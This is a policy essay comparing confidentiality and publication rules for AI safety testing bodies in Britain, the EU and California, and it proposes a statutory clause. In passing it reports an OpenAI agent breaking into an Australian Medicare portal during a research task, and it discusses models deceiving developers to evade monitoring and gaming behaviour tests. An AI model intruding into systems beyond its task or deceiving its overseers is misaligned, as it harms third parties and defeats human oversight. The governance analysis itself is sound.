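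The developer decides what to redact from these documents and can remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. For example, a developer might replace two pages about a filter with a note that it withheld a technical description for cybersecurity reasons, so readers know that something is missing. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that withholds a bad result can't claim that the model passed.

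### What goes to California's emergency office

In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Only staff with a specific need can read the summaries.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office can pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients, so AISI could not count on receiving a copy from California.

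Incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees who raise concerns are exempt from California's public records law. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such a limit on public access, and they argued that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They did not argue that developers would otherwise refuse to report, since reporting is compulsory.

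The public is due to learn about incidents from an annual summary that combines them and leaves out names. The duty to produce it begins on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the only documents published under the law were the developers' own frameworks and transparency reports.

The first summary may omit the year's best-known incident, the OpenAI hack. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to it. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why fairly well. Loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured, and other harm generally has to come from a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

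*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, published by the Governor of California in November 2026, recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These are still proposals. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier transparency laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Who can check a redaction?

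| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the authority | Full model reports and incident reports under the code, and whatever the AI Office demands | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |
| What goes to the public | A safety summary under the code, and a summary of training data | The safety framework, transparency reports and an anonymised annual summary of incidents |
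| Who decides on redactions | The developer for its own summary, and the Commission for documents in a fining case | The developer for its own documents, and the state for the annual summary |
| Who can challenge them | The AI Office can question a summary, and a company can contest disclosure by the Commission | Only the Attorney General can sue a developer |

Developers worry mainly about what happens to the confidential copy. CCIA Europe argued that the draft EU rules gave the Commission too much freedom to decide what to disclose, and that a week was too short to object when many documents were in dispute. It also warned that an expert who tested competing companies' models might leak one company's secrets to another. It wanted proof of good security to be a strict condition of appointing an expert. The final rules require the Commission to assess an expert's security and let developers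 raise concerns about the expert's independence, but keep the one-week limit.

These are reasonable worries about a body that can demand a model's weights, since a stolen copy could let a competitor or a hostile state run the model without having paid to train it. But CCIA Europe did not cite any leak from the AI Office, which had not yet begun to use its powers. The risk also depends heavily on what the Commission asks for, because testing a model on the developer's own servers exposes much less than giving the Commission a copy.

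Researchers have the opposite complaint. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because they can claim a trade secret with little evidence while the authority has to show that it strictly needs the data. The 2026 rules partly address this by letting the Commission make companies substantiate their claims in fining cases. They don't help an academic who suspects that a developer removed an embarrassing result from a published summary.

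That academic can ask the Commission for the full report under the EU's general law on access to documents, and can take a refusal to the European Ombudsman or the courts. The Commission would probably cite commercial interests, and EU courts often let it presume that files from investigations are confidential. Someone who is neither a citizen nor a resident of the EU has no right to make the request, although the Commission may still answer it.

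California gives outsiders even less. The state does not automatically receive the unredacted version of a published document, so officials may know no more than the public about what was redacted. The Attorney General can sue, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis.

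The main gap is therefore the lack of an independent reader who has seen both versions. In the EU, the AI Office could compare them but has not reported doing so. The open letter that Uuk summarises urges the Office to build the capacity to verify developers' claims. California recently passed two laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also says the state needs to strengthen its system for assessing models. An auditor could confirm that a redaction protects a real secret without revealing it.

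### What a British body could still call secret

These laws do not bind British officials, but they affect what officials can plausibly withhold. Most frontier developers sell the same models in Europe, California and Britain. Much of what a developer tells AISI about a released model may therefore appear in a system card, and public information can't normally be confidential under *Coco v Clark*.

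Before answering the journalist's request for AISI's full report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, officials should compare the report with what OpenAI has published. If OpenAI has published the model's success rate on a test and AISI found almost the same rate, it would be hard to show that releasing AISI's figure would harm OpenAI. If OpenAI removed the details of an attack and cited cybersecurity, that gives some support for withholding the same details from AISI's report. But the cybersecurity reason is only the developer's claim, and the Information Commissioner should still test it.

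SB 53 also appears to weaken the case for the "running commentary" policy. It requires large developers to publish how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to name AISI, but if one does, ministers gain little by refusing to confirm AISI's involvement.

Information that a developer has filed elsewhere in confidence, such as a safeguard flaw described in a report to the AI Office, has not become public, so an English court could still protect it. But the filing weakens the argument that a British authority would be asking for something developers never give to governments. A company that sends the AI Office an unredacted report needs a specific reason why the same report would be unsafe with a British authority, such as poor security or more readers.

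Readers could combine a developer's Californian and European reports to work out information that neither gives alone, which is the "mosaic effect" that officials cite against Freedom of Information requests. For example, a Californian report might give the number of times testers attacked a filter but redact the result, while a European summary gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Anyone who reads both can calculate the number of successful attacks. British officials would need to check a proposed release against both documents, and a developer would be wise to make its redactions consistent.

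AISI has the strongest case for withholding information that does not appear in other public documents, including the existence of unannounced models, unfixed flaws, and confidential results from an American agency.

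## What the cases share, where they differ, and how a confidentiality clause could work

In all nine cases, officials can know more than the public. The cases differ on whether information is kept secret only if disclosing it would cause harm, and on who decides what to disclose.

| Case | What it protects | How long | Main gateways | Who can publish named findings | Effect on information requests | Penalty for a leak |
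|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI now | What developers share in confidence | While it stays confidential | Whatever the agreement and the general law allow | AISI and ministers | Most exemptions need a public interest test | Usually a civil claim, though the Official Secrets Act covers some material |
| CMA | Business information it receives through its functions | While the business exists | Consent, its own functions, UK authorities, crime, overseas authorities | The CMA | Absolute exemption | Two years in prison |
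| Financial regulators | Information about anyone, received for regulatory functions | Until lawfully public | Consent, their own functions, bodies the Treasury lists | The regulators, including stress-test results | Absolute exemption | Two years in prison |
| Ofcom | Business information it obtains by using its powers | While the business continues | Its own functions, ministers, coroners, listed foreign regulators | Platforms must publish about themselves, and Ofcom reports too | Absolute exemption | Two years in prison |
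| HSSIB | Evidence about patient safety incidents | Until lawfully public | Serious continuing danger, or a High Court order | HSSIB, which can name organisations | Absolute exemption | A fine |
| ARIA | Nothing specific | Not applicable | Ministers can demand information | ARIA | The Act does not apply, but the environmental rules do | None specific to ARIA |
| Cyber bill | Information shared through its gateways | No fixed period | UK authorities, GCHQ, ministers, listed countries | The regulator or GCHQ | Probably absolute for recipients, qualified for the regulator | No new offence |
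| EU AI Act | Trade secrets, security interests, inspections | Until the authority no longer needs the data | EU authorities, and foreign regulators under an agreement | The Commission, and developers in their own summaries | A separate EU law, with wide exceptions | No offence in the Act itself |
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal use | No fixed period | State bodies and the federal government | Developers, since the state's summary leaves out names | Exempt | None specific to leaks |

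A harsher penalty for disclosure does not reliably mean that the public learns less. The Bank of England works under one of the strictest bars on disclosure in the table, yet it publishes the most detailed results about named companies. ARIA has no such bar, but it can ignore most requests for information. The Bank differs in having an express power to publish and a timetable that it announces before the banks submit anything.

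### What Parliament would have to decide

The choice between a total bar and a harm-based one should depend on the consequences of a wrong decision. Nobody can take back a working method for defeating a safeguard once an official has released it, but wrongly releasing the dates of a test would have very little effect. An AI law could therefore forbid the disclosure of working methods outright and apply a harm test to everything else.

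Parliament would also have to choose between giving the body a power to publish and giving it a duty to publish. A body with only a power can stay silent, and it has a motive to do so if it wants early access to a developer's next model. A duty takes that decision away from officials, who can tell an angry developer that the Act requires them to publish. It also means that a developer with a bad result cannot say the body singled it out. But a body could satisfy a vague duty with an empty report, so the Act would need to list what a report must contain.

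Developers will ask for a right to comment before publication or a right to veto it. METR, the evaluation organisation that AISI wanted to review its July incident, worked under three different arrangements in 2026. Companies received a draft of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week before the planned publication date, as notice and not for approval. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended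 on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Readers therefore lost nothing visible under the veto but a great deal under the weaker right to redact. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the later team saw far more of the company's data. Deeper access tends to lead to more redaction, so a British regulator that could demand everything would hold a lot that it could not publish. Its rules on explaining redactions would therefore matter as much as its powers to obtain information.

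No company had a right to approve METR's early 2026 report, but METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected how it ran the project. It contested redactions only when it had strong reason to, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. AISI depends on developers in much the same way, so it would face similar pressure even with a right to publish.

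### Does secrecy secure cooperation?

Critics tend to underrate the case for promising developers confidentiality in return for access to their models. AISI cannot compel developers to share a model, and Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) Suppose AISI's testers would save a developer £2 million by finding a flaw before launch. If the developer sees a 10% chance of a leak that would cost it £50 million, the expected cost of sharing is £5 million, so it declines. If strict rules cut that chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to £500,000 and it agrees. The public would also benefit from the test, but the developer leaves most of that benefit out of its calculation.

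Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to give METR access similar to an employee's and let METR publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

A subtler risk is that reporting to government might discourage companies from running tests that could reveal dangers, as Mulani and Whittlestone warned in 2023 in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. They suggested specific assurances about how officials would use the results, and perhaps some protection from liability. This is the hardest point for supporters of compulsion to answer, because a power to demand documents is no use if the developer never ran the test. The law would have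 to let officials order a test or run it themselves.

Most of the rest of the argument weakens once access is compulsory. If the developer in the example earns £500 million a year in Britain, an expected cost of £5 million won't make it leave. The platforms that sued Ofcom over its data demands stayed, and banks keep their licences even though the Bank of England publishes their results. Confidentiality may still be fair to such companies, but public bodies no longer need to offer it to get access.

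It might still bring better information. Mulani and Whittlestone noted that mandatory or duplicated reporting may reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. An engineer who wants to help will mention an odd result outside the reporting requirements, which a compliance lawyer would probably leave out. A duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain also wouldn't cover a model that a developer used internally or released elsewhere first. Voluntary cooperation would remain useful in both situations.

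#### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

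The delay was 84 days counting from 18 June, and Kobie (2026) reports officials' anger in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Only about 29 of those days came after OpenAI had documented the breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach during the first 55 days or so, and a disclosure rule can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed. A duty to keep and check agents' logs might have shortened that first period.

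OpenAI said it waited the remaining four weeks because it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it did not cite fear that Australia would publish its report. That fear may have played some part, since companies rarely admit to worrying about bad publicity. But on OpenAI's account, a promise of secrecy would have made no difference, while a 24-hour deadline for a first notice would have brought the news forward by about four weeks.

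The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The news did not reach the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator or Australia's own AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email was sent. Some officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, so here the public body was more anxious about publicity than the company was. For serious incidents, Britain therefore needs a staffed address for warnings and a duty on officials to pass them on by a deadline, as well as a gateway.

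#### Delayed releases in Britain and the EU

The fear that regulation drives models away is easier to test. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The shares Smith cites, 7% for Britain and 11% for the EU, come to roughly 26 and 41 delayed or withheld releases.

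Regulation seems to have been the main cause, and GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases (82%) to it. This was mostly data protection law, especially as it affects training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that other rules, including the EU AI Act, had caused delays. The summary does not list laws on what officials can publish as a cause.

The delays also did less harm than one might infer from the percentages. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the capability index GovAI used. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked highest, although developers there could use it immediately. Meta accounted for a disproportionate share of the delayed and withheld releases, and about 15% of its releases were delayed or withheld in Britain. In the first five months of 2026, neither market missed a public release,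 and GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier.

This is fairly good evidence that companies put up with a lot of regulation to reach British customers. It is weaker evidence about AISI, because GovAI counted public releases, not early access for testers. The data also end before the AI Office gained its powers over developers in August 2026, so they can't show how companies respond to a regulator that can demand a model's weights.

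Secrecy probably helps AISI get unreleased models and private details of safeguards while it depends on voluntary cooperation. The evidence does not support extending that secrecy to test results for models on sale, incident reports or the access agreements themselves. Stricter secrecy would not have prevented the interruption of September 2026, which began with a request from the White House.

### The case for publishing the evidence

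A conclusion that nobody else can check is of limited use when experts disagree about how to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for telling whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor in a mature field can keep the evidence private and certify that a company met the standard, but outsiders need to see the evidence about this risk to work out what the standard should be.

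METR's October assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of that acceleration came from using AI in research. Byrne's committee asked for the full report, but White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing material could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

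In a reply with the same date and title, Byrne said the refusal reinforced concerns that companies put competition before public safety. That is a little unfair. If faster AI research is the danger, a cautious company should avoid publishing ways to speed it up. But Byrne's main point was good. The commercial objection applies to publication and does not explain why a committee can't read the report in private. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

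Sharing with officials is the middle position, and GovAI's 2023 proposal for Britain remains one of the clearest versions. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted companies to give the government voluntary reports on each major training run, ideally with the first a month before training and another a month before release. The reports would list every capability test and its result, the amount of computing power, and the type, number and location of the chips. One policy manager and two technical experts would run the scheme, and only a small trusted group would read the unredacted reports. A written protocol would specify who could use each piece of information and for what.

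Parts of the proposal are out of date, because it predates AISI and the EU's code of practice now does much of what it proposed. But the argument that access to a model can't replace documents still holds, because a tester cannot discover by using a model which tests its developer ran and abandoned. The proposal's weakness is that it does little for the public, since officials could learn that a model was dangerous and stop at advising other officials.

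The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* reported that even the government and regulators had limited information about these models. Their access has improved since AISI began testing, but customers still depend largely on what AISI and the developers choose to publish. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that nothing guarantees action when a public assessment and a company's own assessment differ. Publishing both assessments would not guarantee action either, but a hospital or bank would at least know about the disagreement before buying the model.

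### A clause in plain words

Suppose Parliament turns AISI into a statutory body, here called the institute, with power to demand models and documents. A confidentiality clause might say:

1. This section protects information about a frontier model that the institute receives from a developer, or discovers through access that the developer gives it. It applies only if disclosure would be likely to help someone misuse or copy a model, seriously harm a legitimate commercial interest or damage national security. Sales that a developer loses because of a true safety finding do not count as harm.
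2. Protection ends when the information lawfully becomes public. Otherwise it ends 90 days after the developer fixes a safeguard flaw, on release for the existence of a model, and after two years for everything else. The reviewer can extend a period by up to a year at a time.
3. The institute can share protected information with the recipients listed below. They can use it only for the stated purpose, and need the institute's agreement to pass it on.
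4. Before publishing a named finding, the institute must give the developer ten working days to correct facts and propose redactions. It can shorten this to 24 hours in an emergency. The institute makes the final decision.
5. Within 30 days of a model's release, the institute must publish the model's name, the tests it ran, the results and any disagreement with the developer's assessment. It can remove protected information, but must describe what it removed and say whether its conclusions depend on it. The reviewer can allow a delay if publication would create a serious danger.
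6. An independent reviewer can read everything and can rule on redactions, extensions and delays. Developers and members of the public can both ask for a ruling, and either can appeal to a tribunal.
7. This section does not create an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act.
8. A person who knowingly discloses protected information without permission commits an offence, except where whistleblowing law would protect the disclosure if this section did not make it an offence.

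The first paragraph covers flaws that the institute's own staff discover, which settles the argument over whether information "comes to" a regulator when it does its own tests. The harm test excludes trivial facts. The two-year period matches the CMA's rule of thumb for business data. The separate rule for flaws deals with a problem that the CMA seldom has. The reviewer might extend protection for a repaired flaw if other developers' models were still vulnerable to the same attack.

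The requirement to say whether conclusions depend on redacted evidence comes from METR's terms with Anthropic. It is more useful than a redaction alone because a buyer can treat a safety finding differently if they know its main support has been withheld.

In a real Act, paragraph 7 would need more technical wording to disapply section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act for this clause. Officials could still rely on the exemptions for confidence, national security, crime and commercial interests, so a requester would not obtain a working attack. The public interest test would apply to most of these exemptions.

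| Recipient | Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| GCHQ, including the NCSC, and other security agencies | Stopping attacks and protecting national security | The institute must warn them within 24 hours of finding a serious, continuing danger |
| Regulators, such as Ofgem or the PRA | Their own legal functions | The institute sends only what is relevant |
| Committees of either House of Parliament | Scrutiny of the institute and of AI policy | Members read sensitive material in private and can publish only an agreed version |
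| Accredited auditors | Checking tests and redactions | They have no financial interest in the developer or its competitors |
| Allied testing bodies | Testing models and fixing flaws | A written agreement guarantees similar protection and limits further use |

Parliament needs its own line in the table because MPs would otherwise depend on a company's goodwill, as Byrne did in December. The condition on publishing would have to rest on an agreement with each committee, since the courts won't police what Parliament publishes. A developer might reasonably fear a leak from a committee of eleven politicians, so the institute could let its members read the document in a secure room similar to the CMA's disclosure room, with a technical adviser and no copies.

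Auditors may have ties to the companies they check. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service could certify British testing firms, and certification could include a check for competing interests.

The same check should apply to the institute's own board. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while intending to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked ministers in September what would prevent ARIA's commercially valuable information from being shared. She did not allege that anyone had shared any. Leaving a meeting does little to protect information that a person has already received by email, so the institute should prevent people with such interests from opening the files.

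Sharing with allies helps when several countries test the same model, but each extra recipient adds a risk of a leak. If ten institutes each have an independent 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 18%. Information that makes AI safer is also hard to separate from information that makes it more capable. For example, a method for finding a model's hidden abilities may help a competitor bring them out. The institute should therefore send allies the result and the fix by default, and the method only when they need it.

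### The whistleblowing trap

Under reporting duties, officials hear only from people whom a company or public body has authorised to speak, but others sometimes know more. In October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

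In Great Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a risk to someone's health or safety. The worker must also tell an appropriate person. The conditions for telling a manager or a listed regulator are fairly easy to meet, but those for telling a journalist are much stricter. An employer that dismisses someone for a protected disclosure may have to pay compensation, which has no upper limit, and a confidentiality agreement can't remove the protection.

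Under section 43B(3), which a drafter could easily overlook, a disclosure does not qualify for whistleblowing protection if the person commits an offence by making it. Suppose a tester at the institute learns that a manager has deleted a bad result at a developer's request, and tells an outside regulator. If the only restriction is contractual, the tester can probably claim protection. But if Parliament has made the same disclosure a crime and the regulator is not on the list of permitted recipients, the tester loses that protection, even though the whistleblowing law has not been repealed.

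A confidentiality clause could also put people outside the institute at risk of committing an offence. If an AI law bound everyone who obtained protected information, as section 348 does for the financial regulators, a nurse whose hospital had received a warning about a model could commit an offence by passing the warning to a patient safety group.

Simply exempting "protected disclosures" from the offence would be circular, because employment law protects a disclosure only if making it is not an offence, and under the new law it would not be an offence if it is protected. Paragraph 8 of the draft clause avoids this by requiring a court to ask whether the disclosure would have been protected if the new offence did not exist. The exemption should not cover a working attack, because a tester can tell a regulator that the institute hid a failure without giving a newspaper the words that cause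 it.

AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), which discusses American law, recommends protecting disclosures that a worker reasonably believes show a problem, without restricting the range of risks covered. British law already uses reasonable belief for the wrongdoing itself. But under section 43B(3), protection depends on whether the worker actually committed an offence by making the disclosure, so someone who misreads a complicated gateway could lose protection unless the offence allows for an honest mistake. AIWI also mentions covering evaluation organisations. An evaluator's staff in Britain have rights against their own employer, but those rights give little protection if a developer responds by ending the evaluator's access.

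Two gaps would remain. The whistleblowing provisions do not apply to people who work for GCHQ, so an analyst at the NCSC would have less protection than a tester at the institute who read the same file. Parliamentary privilege protects evidence that a witness formally gives to a committee, but a worker who emails an MP privately cannot safely rely on it.

### One finding under three laws

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, lets the institute test an unreleased model. On 12 January 2027, the testers find wording that gets past the model's cyberattack filter in 40 of 200 attempts. Larkfield launches the model on 1 March but doesn't finish repairing the filter until 20 April. On 6 April, before the repair is finished, a journalist asks the institute for its full report.

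Because no statute bars disclosure, much depends on the access agreement. The institute can probably warn the NCSC in January, but if the agreement is unclear, its lawyers may spend several days checking. It can publish the 20% failure rate after the launch, or decide not to because it wants access to Larkfield's next model. The journalist can challenge that decision. Officials would withhold the wording, and probably the private details of the filter, but they would have to show why the public interest favours hiding the failure rate from customers already using the model. The journalist might win on appeal in 2028, but Larkfield would probably have replaced the model by then. A tester who leaked the rate could lose their job, but would have a reasonable chance of whistleblowing protection if the flaw endangered people.

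Under the draft clause, the institute must warn the NCSC by 13 January if it considers the danger serious and continuing. Larkfield sees a draft in February and can dispute the facts. By 31 March the institute must publish the model's name and the failure rate, with a note that it has left out the wording and that this does not affect the conclusion. Larkfield might ask the reviewer for a delay until the repair is ready, arguing that attackers could use the figure to decide where to look. That argument has some force, because a 20% success rate would tempt attackers. But hospitals and banks also use the model, and they can add their own protection only if they know about the flaw. The reviewer might allow a delay of two or three weeks while the institute privately warns the largest customers.

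The journalist's request on 6 April would therefore concern what the report left out. The institute would probably release the test dates and its correspondence with Larkfield, with technical details removed, but withhold the wording. Protection for the wording would end on 19 July, 90 days after the repair, unless the reviewer extended it. After that, the institute could still use the crime-prevention exemption to refuse a request for the wording if it still worked on other models.

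The third law excludes the institute from the Freedom of Information Act and neither forbids nor requires it to publish. The institute can publish the failure rate or withhold it, and it can reject the journalist's request without giving a reason. As with ARIA, the journalist could ask a government department for any copy it holds, but could not obtain the NCSC's copy either. Larkfield might prefer this design at first, but it gives the company no right to see a draft and creates no offence if an official leaks the company's secrets.

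Suppose the institute's draft report gives 40 failures and the final version gives four, either because Larkfield spotted a scoring error or because the institute gave in to a complaint. Under the draft clause, the reviewer can compare the two versions without waiting for a request. If there is no bar on disclosure, the Information Commissioner can compare them only after someone requests them, is refused and complains. Under the third law, a requester does not have that route.
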